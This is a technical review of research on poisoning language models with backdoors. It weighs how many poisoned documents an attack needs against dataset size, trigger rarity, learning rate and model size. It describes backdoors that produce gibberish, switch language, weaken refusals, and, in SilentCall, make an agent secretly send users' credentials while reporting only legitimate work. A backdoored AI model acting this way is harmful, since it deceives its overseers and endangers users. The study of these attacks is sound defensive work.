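| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.000065% | 0.00016% | 0.00032% |

No fixed threshold fraction can explain the results in this table. In the largest model, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor at 0.00016%, while 100 failed to do so in the smallest model at 0.0014%, a fraction almost nine times higher.

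These results also agree with the earlier ones when measured in tokens. Souly and colleagues found a threshold between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 tokens (250 documents), which is within the range of 100,000 to a million tokens implied by Zhang and colleagues' rates. The agreement is only rough because the two groups wrote different poison and scored it differently, and Zhang's group tested after fine-tuning rather than before.

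### How fast could the required count be growing?

"Near-constant" leaves room for some growth, and the experiment puts a limit on it. Suppose, as in the first section, that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs grows as *n*^β, where *n* is the size of the corpus. At every size the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. The growth would be fastest if the threshold had been just above 100 for the smallest corpus, the 6 billion tokens of the half-length runs, and just below 250 for the largest, 260 billion. The requirement would then have risen 2.5 times while the data grew about 43 times, which gives

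β = ln 2.5 / ln 43 ≈ 0.24.

The true β could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.24, but it can't be ½ or anywhere near 1, the value if backdoors needed a fixed fraction of poisoned documents. In the worst case, β = 0.24, backdooring a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 70B reportedly was, would take about 670 poisoned documents. This assumes that the same trend continues through another 58-fold increase in data, which nobody has tested.

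Because the models grew along with the corpora, the growth in model size could hide a protective effect of the extra clean data. The half-length and double-length runs test for this effect by varying the amount of data while keeping the model size fixed. In the 600-million-parameter model, gibberish began after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether the corpus held 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it began after about 100 to 200 at 20, 40 and 80 billion tokens.

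This check is weaker than the headline comparison because the data varied only fourfold. The same worst-case reasoning gives β = ln 2.5 / ln 4, or about 0.66, so success at 250 poisoned documents and failure at 100 don't rule out a square-root rule for a model of fixed size. The timing is better evidence, because under a square-root rule the number of poisoned documents processed before the gibberish began would double between the shortest and longest runs. The published curves show no such shift, although a smaller one could go unnoticed with three runs per setting and a good deal of spread.

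By the time a 13-billion-parameter model has processed 125 poisoned documents, it has gone through about 65 billion tokens if the corpus contains 500 such documents, and about 130 billion if it contains 250. Despite this twofold difference in clean data per poisoned document, perplexity stayed low in both cases until about 100 to 125 poisoned documents and then climbed steeply. The 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. This suggests that runs with only 100 poisoned documents failed because they ended at about the point where perplexity began to rise in the others.

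### Spacing out the poison

Pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested a wider range of mixtures by continuing to train Pythia 6.9B (6.9 billion parameters) from saved copies. They used a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. A change of language is easy to verify, and scoring it doesn't favor more capable models, as grading the harmfulness of answers might.

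Souly and colleagues separately varied the poison density, meaning the share of poisoned sequences in each poisoned batch, and how often poisoned batches appeared among clean ones.

When Souly and colleagues put more clean batches between the poisoned ones and kept the density of poison within the poisoned batches the same, the model needed more training steps to learn the backdoor but the same number of poisoned sequences. With a higher density, the model needed slightly fewer steps but more poisoned sequences to reach the same attack success rate. This fits their hypothesis that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. The poison count is therefore a good predictor of attack success at a fixed density, but a poorer one when the density varies.

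They also tested whether a model already trained on more clean text was harder to poison. They took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches (about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens) and trained each on ten batches made up entirely of poison. All three copies used the same learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. Each copy had a high attack success rate after four batches. With the learning rates from Pythia's original schedule, the results were similar but noisier for the earliest copy.

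Four full batches contain 4,096 poisoned sequences, about 16 times the 250 documents used in the main experiment. The two counts are not directly comparable because the experiments differed in behaviour, density and learning rate. In both experiments, the amount of clean data had little or no effect over the range tested.

The poison did little visible damage otherwise. A model given five poisoned batches followed by 995 clean ones scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests and behaved normally on prompts without a trigger. However, it at first sometimes switched to German when a prompt contained a phrase similar to the trigger.

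### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning experiments can vary the amount of clean data a hundredfold with modest compute. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The training data also paired harmful requests without the trigger with refusals, so that the model would learn to refuse unless it saw the trigger. The remaining examples were harmless. The researchers varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, mixed in the poisoned examples at random, and ran each setting five times.

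The attack success rate closely followed the number of poisoned examples and barely changed with the amount of clean data. The poisoned models still refused nearly all harmful requests that lacked the trigger. Fine-tuning lowered the model's general ability, but the poison did not cause the drop. On one set of easy science questions, the original model answered 95% correctly, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples including 100 poisoned ones answered 75%, and a model fine-tuned without poison answered 50%. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned training set did less harm because it was more varied. They tested only 100 questions, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

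They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again made little difference, but GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama. They could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of the service. The model's size, the learning rate or the fine-tuning method could each be responsible.

The clearest numbers come from a second task on GPT-3.5-turbo, in which the trigger made the model answer English questions in German. The training sets held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The model went through each set once, one example at a time, so each poisoned example had its own training step. For all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. A defender who had found that an attack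 on the smallest set needed at least 5% poison, and assumed the same for the largest, would have expected an attacker to need 5,000 poisoned examples.

The thresholds are approximate. Souly and colleagues ran most of the smaller settings two or three times, but most settings with 100,000 examples only once because of the cost. The clean questions were also much less varied than pretraining text.

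The learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. With 1,000 examples in total, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% at the lowest learning rate and 20 at the highest, which was 16 times greater. Llama showed the same tendency. This makes sense because a larger step lets the model learn more from each example, including the poisoned ones. By contrast, a hundredfold change in the clean data left the number between 50 and 90. An attacker who does not know the developer's learning rate cannot know the exact number needed. A developer could raise that number by training with smaller steps, but the model would then also learn more slowly from the clean examples.

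### Formulas for the required count

Souly and colleagues also looked for formulas relating the attack success rate to the size of the dataset, *n*, and the poison count, *k*. They used symbolic regression, in which a program builds many candidate formulas from a short list of operations and searches for simple ones that fit the data. They required the average error to be below one percentage point on data held back from the fitting. For Llama, the result was

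attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*).

With no poisoned examples (*k* = 0), the exponent is −1 and the predicted success rate is 0.86/*n*, which is close to zero. Each additional poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.86, moving it closer to zero. Since *n*⁰ = 1, the predicted success rate rises towards a maximum of 86%.

To find the count needed for 80% success, set the left side to 0.8 and take logarithms:

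0.86^*k* = ln(0.86/0.8) / ln *n* ≈ 0.072 / ln *n*.

For *n* = 1,000, ln *n* is about 6.9, so 0.86^*k* has to fall to about 0.0105, which takes 30 poisoned examples. For *n* = 100,000, ln *n* is about 11.5, so 0.86^*k* has to fall to about 0.0063, which takes 34. A dataset 100 times larger therefore needs about four more poisoned examples.

Taking logarithms once more gives *k* as a function of *n*:

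*k* ≈ (ln ln *n* + 2.63) / 0.151.

In this sense, the required count grows extremely slowly, like log log *n*. Squaring the size of the dataset, for instance from 1,000 examples to a million, raises the requirement by 4.6 examples.

The formula for GPT-3.5-turbo on the language task has a similar form:

attack success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*).

Solving the formula in the same way gives about 32 poisoned examples for 80% success at *n* = 1,000 and about 37 at *n* = 100,000. Both are well below the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues report from the experiment. At 50 poisoned examples, where the real success rate was at most 80%, the formula predicts 97% for the smallest dataset and 95% for the largest. These gaps are inconsistent with the stated average error of 0.8 percentage points.

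Rounding is the most likely cause of the discrepancy. The required count is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number printed as 0.9, so a small change in that number changes the count a lot. A fitted value of 0.94, which rounds to 0.9, would give about 54 examples for the smallest dataset and 63 for the largest, both within the reported range. Without the unrounded values this is a guess, but the formula as printed is not reliable for predicting counts for GPT-3.5-turbo. The Llama formula gives its constants to two digits and is less sensitive to rounding.

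The third formula, for Pythia, does not contain *n* at all:

attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^*k*).

The formula gives a success rate of 80% at *k* ≈ 3.2. The accompanying table defines *k* as the number of poisoned samples, but reaching 80% after three samples would contradict the experiments described above. The formula matches them if *k* counts fully poisoned batches of 1,024 sequences, since four such batches produced a high success rate.

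Souly and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact form of these equations. Many different functions look similar over the range they studied, and small changes to the data or to the list of permitted operations can produce a different formula. The dependence on *n* is also based on datasets whose sizes span only two orders of magnitude.

The finding of slow growth doesn't depend on the double logarithm. A power law through the two Llama values, 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in one of 100,000, has an exponent of about 0.023. For a dataset of 100 million examples, the power law gives 39 poisoned examples and the log log formula gives 37. A fixed fraction of 3%, the share that 30 examples make up in a set of 1,000, would require three million. Any forecast beyond 100,000 examples assumes that the trend continues, which a curve fitted to smaller datasets can't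 establish.

### Where the near-constant count applies

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, both less than a fifth of Chinchilla's figures, and more recent models have used far more data. UK AISI's statement that the required number of poisoned documents did not increase with model or dataset size applies to the four sizes tested, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold.

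The behaviours were also simple. The main backdoor only requires a model to produce random text after one phrase, and switching to German is not much harder. Anthropic notes that earlier work had found it harder to plant backdoors that tamper with code or bypass safety training. A harder behaviour may need more poisoned examples, and the fine-tuned tool-use backdoor in *SilentCall* (2026) never worked with fewer than 750.

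The figure of 250 documents is approximate and specific to one setup. Souly and colleagues tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents in pretraining, so the real threshold there could be 120 or 240. Elsewhere in the same study, the count needed ranged from 20 examples, for GPT-3.5-turbo at a high learning rate, to about 4,000 sequences, for Pythia on fully poisoned batches. The number depends on the behaviour, the learning rate, the density of the poison and the model. The experiments support only the narrower claim that, when these are held steady, adding clean data barely changes the number.

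The poisoned documents had about the same average length in every pretraining run, so the experiment also does not show whether 250 much shorter documents, or far fewer long ones, would have worked. Document length would matter to a defender who counts suspicious pages.

The success rates in the pretraining runs were also measured on models that had not yet been fine-tuned into assistants. In separate, smaller tests, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean examples could weaken or nearly remove a backdoor, so enough poisoned documents to plant a backdoor may not be enough to keep it in the finished product.

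## Does the near-constant count hold for harder behaviours and other training stages?

The experiments by Souly and colleagues support the claims that the number of poisoned examples predicts a backdoor's success better than their share of the data, and that this number is small. Either claim could be true without the other. If a backdoor needed 20,000 poisoned documents in every corpus from ten billion tokens to ten trillion, adding clean data would not prevent it, but an attacker would have to plant 80 times as many documents as in the 250-document attack. If a backdoor takes hold with 50 examples in a dataset of 1,000, the number is small, but that result alone doesn't show whether a dataset of 100,000 would need 50 examples or 5,000.

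Almost any poisoning experiment can test the second claim, but testing the first requires varying the amount of clean data independently of the number of poisoned samples. Several groups have tested other behaviours since Souly and colleagues published their results in October 2025, but only some varied the clean data in this way.

### Backdoors that took a hundred examples or fewer

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, studied a backdoor that weakens a chatbot's refusals. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request containing the trigger with a one-word answer agreeing to help, so the training data contained no harmful answers. For every poisoned example, they added a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, and filled the rest of the dataset with ordinary instructions. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 5 to 250 and the dataset size from 1,000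 to 10,000, using two Llama chatbots with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

The fine-tuned models were tested on harmful requests that the original models had refused. As the poison count rose from 20 to 50, the share of triggered answers that began with the agreeing word climbed to nearly 100%. Harmful answers also became common at around 50 poisoned examples and levelled off at 60% to 80% of triggered requests. Dataset size and model size made little difference. Fifty examples are 5% of a dataset of 1,000 and 0.5% of a dataset of 10,000, so a fixed threshold fraction can't explain these results.

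If the threshold for the agreeing word was between 20 and 50 examples at every size, the required count grew by at most a factor of 2.5 while the data grew tenfold. The growth exponent β would then be at most ln 2.5 / ln 10, or about 0.4, which is slightly below the ½ of a square-root rule. The estimate is rough because it comes from medians of three runs, and results varied more between runs at low poison counts.

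GPT-3.5-turbo learned only part of the behaviour. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned it on datasets of 1,000 and 2,500 examples, about 50 poisoned examples were enough in both cases to make it give the agreeing word almost every time. But it stopped after that word, and it produced almost no harmful answers at any higher poison count they tried, up to 400. Whether the attack succeeded therefore depends on whether success means agreeing to the request or answering it.

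In another version of the experiment, Tan and colleagues removed every harmful request from the training data and attached the trigger to harmless ones. The agreeing word then became reliable only at about 150 poisoned examples, three times as many as before. The 1-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to only about 20% of triggered harmful requests, compared with about 5% of untriggered ones.

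In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) also found that an attack could work with few poisoned examples. Their trigger is the length of the input, and the basic attack makes a model that classifies text choose the attacker's category whenever the length meets a set condition. With 90 poisoned examples, the attack success rate averaged 91%, and it levelled off near 100% when about 5% of the data was poisoned.

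In that test, Wen and colleagues varied the poisoning rate, so the count and the fraction rose together. The result shows that 90 examples can be enough in one dataset, but not whether the number needed would stay at 90 or grow proportionally in a dataset ten times the size.

They did test clean examples that met the trigger condition but had the correct label. These examples lower the conditional contamination fraction, the poisoned share of documents that contain the trigger. When the trigger required one exact length, the attack success rate was 97% with 20 of these examples in the training data and 78% with 100. When the trigger covered every length above a threshold, the rate fell only from 98% to 95%. So 100 clean examples that contain the trigger can noticeably reduce attack success, at least when the trigger is narrow.

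### A tool-use backdoor that took about a thousand

*SilentCall* studies a more elaborate behaviour in an agent, a model that completes tasks by issuing commands to software. When the trigger is present, the backdoored agent does what the user asked but also issues a command that sends the user's credentials to the attacker. Its reply mentions only the legitimate work.

To find out how much poison this takes, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, 161 times. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign ones from 795 to 3,181, and repeated each combination near the threshold with four random seeds. They counted a run as successful if the agent issued the malicious command on at least 90% of triggered requests.

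No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when the poison made up almost half of the data. Runs commonly succeeded from about 1,000 examples. This is far more than the 50 to 90 that taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, so the claim that the count is small is weaker for this behaviour. A contractor who supplies fine-tuning data could still add a thousand poisoned examples, but they would be a large part of a dataset of a few thousand.

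The claim that the poison count matters more than the poisoned fraction is better supported. The table below groups the runs by poisoned fraction.

| Poisoned share | 0–15% | 15–25% | 25–35% | 35–45% | 45–55% | 55–65% | 65–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 0 of 18 | 2 of 29 | 22 of 48 | 6 of 17 | 12 of 25 | 17 of 20 | 4 of 4 |

*SilentCall* cites the dip in success between poisoning fractions of 25–35% and 35–45% as evidence that the fraction doesn't determine success. This evidence is weak, because the dip is from 46% to 35% in a group of only 17 runs and could easily be chance. Success otherwise rises with the fraction, but it would do so even if only the count mattered, because the benign data varied only fourfold and runs with high fractions therefore tended to have high counts.

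Twenty-four runs succeeded with less than 35% poison, while runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples failed with up to nearly 49%. No fixed threshold fraction is consistent with both results.

Every run made two passes over its data, so adding benign examples also added training steps. With 1,000 poisoned examples and batches of 32, a run with 795 benign examples had about 112 steps, and a run with 3,181 had about 261. The extra steps could have helped the model learn the malicious command and hidden some of the benign data's weakening effect. The experiment also used only one size of model and one malicious command.

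Chance also had a large effect. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, differing only in random seed, ended with attack success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses were nearly identical, so a developer could not have told from the loss which runs had picked up the backdoor. The figure of 1,000 poisoned examples is best understood as the point where success becomes likely, since even 2,000 sometimes failed.

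### More benign data hid the backdoor better

In *SilentCall*, the ratio of poisoned to benign examples did affect whether the agent behaved normally without the trigger. The agent issued the malicious command on at most 2% of untriggered requests in 31 of the 36 successful runs where poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, but in only 7 of the 27 where they did.

With 795 benign examples, the fewest in the range, none of the 11 successful runs stayed quiet. The median run issued the malicious command on 94% of ordinary requests, so the agent's owner would notice almost immediately. With 3,181 benign examples, the most in the range, all 23 successful runs stayed quiet, and the median run issued the command on 0.3% of ordinary requests.

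If a developer had unknowingly collected 1,000 poisoned examples of this kind, diluting them with more benign ones would probably have left the backdoor in place and made it harder to find. Tan and colleagues observed something similar in GPT-3.5-turbo. With the same number of poisoned examples, the model gave harmful answers to about 15% of untriggered harmful requests when the dataset had 1,000 examples and to almost none when it had 2,500.

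### Planting an agent backdoor during pretraining

Hu and colleagues also studied an agent, but they poisoned the pretraining data. Their backdoor makes the agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then gave each three rounds of clean training: fine-tuning on example conversations, training on human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They tested two triggers, a rare string that an attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads, and an ordinary string that can occur in a user's own request.

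They sampled 32 responses to each of about 1,000 prompts and counted a prompt as a success if at least one response contained the attacker's command. They chose this generous measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs it to work only once. Models trained without poison never produced the command, so even a very low rate is a sign of the backdoor.

With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate after all the training stages was 0% in every run. These runs covered all three model sizes, though the largest was tested only with the ordinary trigger. With 2,500 documents, the success rate was at most 0.1% in the two smaller models and 1.4% in the largest.

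The table below shows the results with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger. The corpora were roughly Chinchilla-optimal.

| Model parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Prompts with at least one success in 32 | Successful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |

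Neither the count nor the fraction predicts these results. The count is the same in all three rows, yet the success rate varies from under 1% to over 20%. The fraction falls from row to row, while the success rate rises and then falls.

The 20.8% may be a lucky result. Hu and colleagues also trained the same size of model on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, which is a higher fraction and ten times as many poisoned tokens, but the average over three seeds was only 4.0%, with a range of 0.3% to 9.4%. More poison is unlikely to make a backdoor weaker, so either chance or the different length of the training runs probably explains the gap. Each row in the table is a single run, including the two for the largest model in which 2,500 documents gave 1.4% and 50,000 gave 0.8%, a difference that Hu and colleagues attribute to noise.

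These results are hard to compare with the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues, partly because Hu and colleagues used much shorter documents. Hu and colleagues report that 50,000 documents made up 0.01% of 100 billion tokens, which works out at 200 tokens each, compared with an average of 1,680 for Souly and colleagues. An attack with 250 documents therefore supplied about 50,000 poisoned tokens in one study and 420,000 in the other. The runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, are a fairer comparison, and they still had almost no effect.

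Souly and colleagues scored their models straight after pretraining, whereas Hu and colleagues report their main results after all the later training. A rate of 0% after later training could mean that the backdoor never formed or that clean training removed it. Testing straight after pretraining doesn't show which happened, because the models had not yet learned the conversation format that the agent uses. In the 4-billion-parameter model with 0.1% poison and the ordinary trigger, for example, the average success rate was 30% after pretraining and 92% after the first round of fine-tuning, and the later stages barely changed it.

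The count was not small for this behaviour. The experiment provides much weaker evidence on whether the count matters more than the fraction, because the corpus grew with the model and most settings had only one run. A proper test would require training models of one size on several corpus sizes with the same poisoned documents.

### Model size

Hu and colleagues isolated the effect of model size in their main experiment by training all three models on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, which kept both the poison count and the fraction constant. The table gives the average success rate over three seeds after all the training stages, with the lowest and highest rates in brackets.

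| Model parameters | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

Larger models were more vulnerable to the same poison, although the ranges for the two smaller models overlap. With the ordinary trigger, the share of individual responses containing the command rose even more steeply with model size, from 0.7% to 10.9% to 50.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rarely seen association through later training.

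If larger models need less poison, model size could mask a protective effect of clean data. Souly and colleagues partly ruled this out for the gibberish backdoor, but Hu and colleagues did not run an equivalent check for the agent backdoor.

Model size had little effect in the fine-tuning experiments with small poison counts. Tan and colleagues found about the same threshold at 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Wen and colleagues found attack success rates near 100% for models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The second result can't rule out an effect of size, because an easy behaviour with plenty of poison can push success rates so high that there is no room for larger models to differ from smaller ones. A harder behaviour could reveal a difference.

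### Is there a universal number?

These studies provide little support for 250 poisoned documents as a general figure. That number had no effect when the target behaviour was harder than producing gibberish, the documents were shorter and the model went through several rounds of clean training. Nor is 250 a reliable minimum, because 50 examples were enough for Tan and colleagues in fine-tuning.

The results are broadly consistent with harder behaviours needing more poison, but no study has varied the difficulty of the behaviour while holding everything else constant. The experiments that needed 50 examples and those that needed 1,000 also used different models, learning rates, batches and definitions of success. Souly and colleagues found that the learning rate and the density of the poison change the required count. The poison in *SilentCall* was very dense, with 1,000 poisoned and 3,181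 benign examples, so a batch of 32 would contain about eight poisoned ones. Some of the difference in poison count may therefore come from the training setup.

How the poison is written can matter more than any of these. Hu and colleagues wrote two sets of poisoned documents with the same trigger and command, each making up 0.1% of the corpus. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, one set had a success rate of 92.7% and the other 3.2%. Any published count is therefore an upper limit on what an attacker needs in that setting, since fewer documents might be enough if they were better written.

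By contrast, both later fine-tuning studies that varied clean data independently are consistent with the claim that the count matters more than the fraction, though they cover narrow ranges, tenfold for Tan and colleagues and fourfold for *SilentCall*. For pretraining, only Souly and colleagues have so far provided evidence that separates the effect of the count from that of the fraction. The table below compares the studies.

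| Study | Training stage | Behaviour | Poison needed | Range of data tested | Were count and fraction separated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Produces gibberish | Between 100 and 250 documents | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Yes, but only over a fourfold range at a fixed model size |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning (GPT-3.5-turbo) | Switches language | 50 to 90 examples | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | Yes, over a hundredfold range |
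| Tan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Agrees to harmful requests | About 50 examples, or 150 if the training data contains no harmful requests | 1,000 to 10,000 examples | Yes, over a tenfold range |
| Wen and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Puts texts in the attacker's category | 90 examples were enough for 91% success | Only the poisoning rate varied | No |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning | Secretly sends out the user's credentials | At least 750 examples, usually 1,000 or more | 795 to 3,181 benign examples | Yes, over a fourfold range |
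| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, tested after further clean training | Runs the attacker's command | 250 documents failed; 50,000 gave success rates of 0.6% to 20.8% | 15 to 100 billion tokens | No, because model size changed with the corpus |

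## Do the fraction-based theorems contradict the experiments?

The theorems of robust statistics mostly do not contradict the experiments. They put an upper limit on the harm that 250 bad documents can do, and that limit shrinks as clean data is added. In the pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents did roughly the same harm in a corpus of 12 billion tokens as in one of 260 billion. These results would conflict if they concerned the same training method and the same kind of harm, but they differ in both.

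### Different training methods, different harms

The guarantees apply to methods that limit how much any one example can change the result. Souly and colleagues trained their models in the ordinary way, for which the theorems establish no such limit, so a backdoor in one of those models can't refute the theorems.

The theorems also limit only the average harm over clean inputs, where a trigger is rare or absent, so a model can meet the guarantee and still have a working backdoor.

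The experiments do contradict the common assumption that a backdoor needs a fixed share of the data. That assumption implies that every clean document offsets some of the poison, even one unrelated to the trigger.

### The poisoned share of documents that contain the trigger

A more relevant quantity is the conditional contamination fraction, the poisoned share of only those documents that contain the trigger. If a corpus has *k* poisoned documents and *n* clean ones, and the trigger appears in a share *q* of the clean ones, then

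conditional contamination fraction = *k*/(*k* + *qn*).

There is a simple reason to expect this fraction to matter. A language model learns by adjusting its probabilities to make the training text as likely as possible. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the attacker's text after the trigger. The *k* poisoned documents favour a high *p*, and the *qn* clean documents that contain the trigger favour a low one. Together they add

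−*k* log *p* − *qn* log(1 − *p*)

to the total loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives *p* = *k*/(*k* + *qn*), so a model that fitted its data perfectly would produce the attacker's text after the trigger exactly as often as the training data does. If the model has enough capacity to treat the trigger separately from everything else, clean documents without the trigger contribute only terms that do not contain *p*. Adding a billion of them leaves the best value of *p* unchanged.

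The table below shows this reference's own calculation, which applies the formula to 250 poisoned documents. It assumes that clean documents average 1,000 tokens, so a corpus of 12 billion tokens holds 12 million documents and one of 260 billion holds 260 million.

| How often the trigger appears in clean documents (*q*) | Conditional fraction, 12 million documents | Conditional fraction, 260 million documents |
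|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 68% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 1% |

The ordinary contamination fraction in the larger corpus is about 0.0001% in every row. In the first row, the poison is the only evidence the model gets about what follows the trigger. Even the most robust estimators have a breakdown point of one half, so a method that used only documents containing the trigger would have no protection once most of them were poisoned. When the fraction is counted among those documents, robust statistics therefore predicts that the attack will succeed. The pretraining experiments probably belong in or near the first row, because researchers usually choose triggers that are very unlikely to appear in ordinary text.

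The formula predicts that adding clean data dilutes the poison only if that data contains the trigger. When *qn* is much larger than *k*, the conditional fraction is close to *k*/(*qn*), so doubling the corpus roughly halves it. To keep the fraction constant, an attacker then has to add poison in proportion to the corpus, as under the fixed-fraction rule. If the trigger appears in one clean document in 10,000, an attacker would need 1,200 poisoned documents to match the clean uses in the smaller corpus and 26,000 in the larger one. If the trigger never appears in clean text, corpus size should make no difference.

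The length-trigger experiments by Wen and colleagues partly fit this prediction. Correctly labelled examples that met the trigger condition weakened the attack noticeably when the trigger was one exact length, but only slightly when it was a range of lengths, so their effect depends on more than their number.

Hu and colleagues found that an ordinary string worked better as a trigger than a rare one. This seems to go against the prediction, but the conditional fraction was probably high for both triggers. They planted about 500,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per clean document, clean uses of the ordinary string would outnumber poisoned ones only if it appeared in more than one clean document in 200, and few strings are that common.

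The conditional fraction has other limits. It ignores the order of the training data, although Souly and colleagues found that clean training after the poison slowly weakens a backdoor. It also does not account for clean data that strengthens a backdoor. A single poisoned document with a unique trigger gives a conditional fraction of 100%, yet 100 documents were not enough in the pretraining runs. The fraction can explain why the required count does not grow with the corpus, but not why the count is in the hundreds.

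### Theorems about attacks on a single input

Some fraction-based theorems come closer to the experiments because they concern an attacker who targets a particular input. Learning theorists call this instance-targeted poisoning. In this setting, *n* training examples and one test example come from the same clean distribution. The attacker sees all of them and replaces up to ε*n* of the training examples to try to make the trained classifier get that test example wrong.

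Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, proved that learning remains possible if the number of replaced examples grows more slowly than the training set size *n*. A fixed count doesn't grow, so their theorem seems to imply that 250 poisoned documents will be harmless in a large enough corpus.

The guarantee depends on an unusual training method. In the simplest version, the learner trains on a random sample of only √(*n*/*k*) examples. Each has a *k*/*n* chance of being poisoned, so the chance that the sample contains any poison is at most √(*k*/*n*). With 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, the sample would hold about 1,020 documents and the chance of any poison would be below 0.1%, but 1,020 documents are too few to train a useful language model. A second method trains separate classifiers on separate blocks of the data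 and combines their predictions by vote. It uses much more of the data but is no closer to ordinary training.

The theorem also does not cover inputs with a backdoor trigger that never appears in clean text, because its guarantee applies only to most test examples drawn from the clean distribution.

Gao and colleagues showed, however, that an attacker who can replace a constant share ε of the data can potentially push the error up to 100%. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) assumed that some classifier in the family makes no mistakes on clean data, and found that the lowest error any learner can guarantee is proportional to *d*ε. Here *d* is the family's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of capacity. It is the largest number of inputs to which the classifiers in the family can assign every possible combination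 of labels.

Their learner reaches this error by splitting the data into about 7ε*n* blocks, training a classifier on each, and taking a majority vote. An attacker who replaces ε*n* examples can tamper with at most a seventh of the blocks, so the vote is wrong only if more than a third of the classifiers would be wrong even without tampering. A good learner trained on *m* clean examples has an error of about *d*/*m*, which is about 7*d*ε for a block of about 1/(7ε) examples. Hanneke and colleagues also proved that on some distributions no learner can do much better.

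*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies the harder case in which no classifier in the family is perfect. One of its examples shows where the factor *d* comes from. There are *d* coins, each with its own unknown bias, and a training set of *n* tosses, about *n*/*d* for each coin. The learner has to predict the next toss of one coin. An attacker who knows which coin it will be can concentrate all the corruption on that coin's tosses, and so corrupts a share *d*ε of them. With 1,000 coins, a million tosses and 250 corrupted ones, the overall contamination fraction is 0.025%, but the fraction for the chosen coin is 25%. That 25% is a conditional contamination fraction, with the coin in place of the trigger.

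In the coin example, unrelated clean data could help if all the coins had similar biases, because a learner could use the tosses of the other 999 to estimate the one under attack. Chornomaz and colleagues had to draw the biases independently to rule this out. Clean documents without the trigger could protect a language model in the same way if training gave it a strong tendency to ignore unfamiliar phrases. The experiments suggest that a few hundred poisoned examples are enough to overcome any such tendency.

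### Capacity that grows with the data

Replacing ε with *k*/*n* in the result of Hanneke and colleagues gives an error of about *d* × *k*/*n*. If the capacity *d* is fixed, the error falls as *n* grows. If *d* grows in proportion to *n*, the error depends only on *k*. Chornomaz and colleagues found that the unavoidable extra error in their harder setting is about √(*d*ε), where *d* and *n* cancel in the same way. Developers enlarge their models along with their corpora, so this looks like an explanation for the near-constant count.

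It is only a heuristic, because the bound is vacuous at such sizes. The number of parameters is a crude stand-in for *d*, and a Chinchilla-optimal model has one parameter for every 20 tokens, or 50 for every 1,000-token document. With 250 poisoned documents, *dk*/*n* is then 12,500 at every model size. An error rate can't exceed 1, so an upper limit of 12,500 doesn't constrain it. Even one poisoned document gives 50. The lower limit doesn't help either, because Hanneke and colleagues proved it only up to an error of 1%, and for specially constructed distributions that may look nothing like real text.

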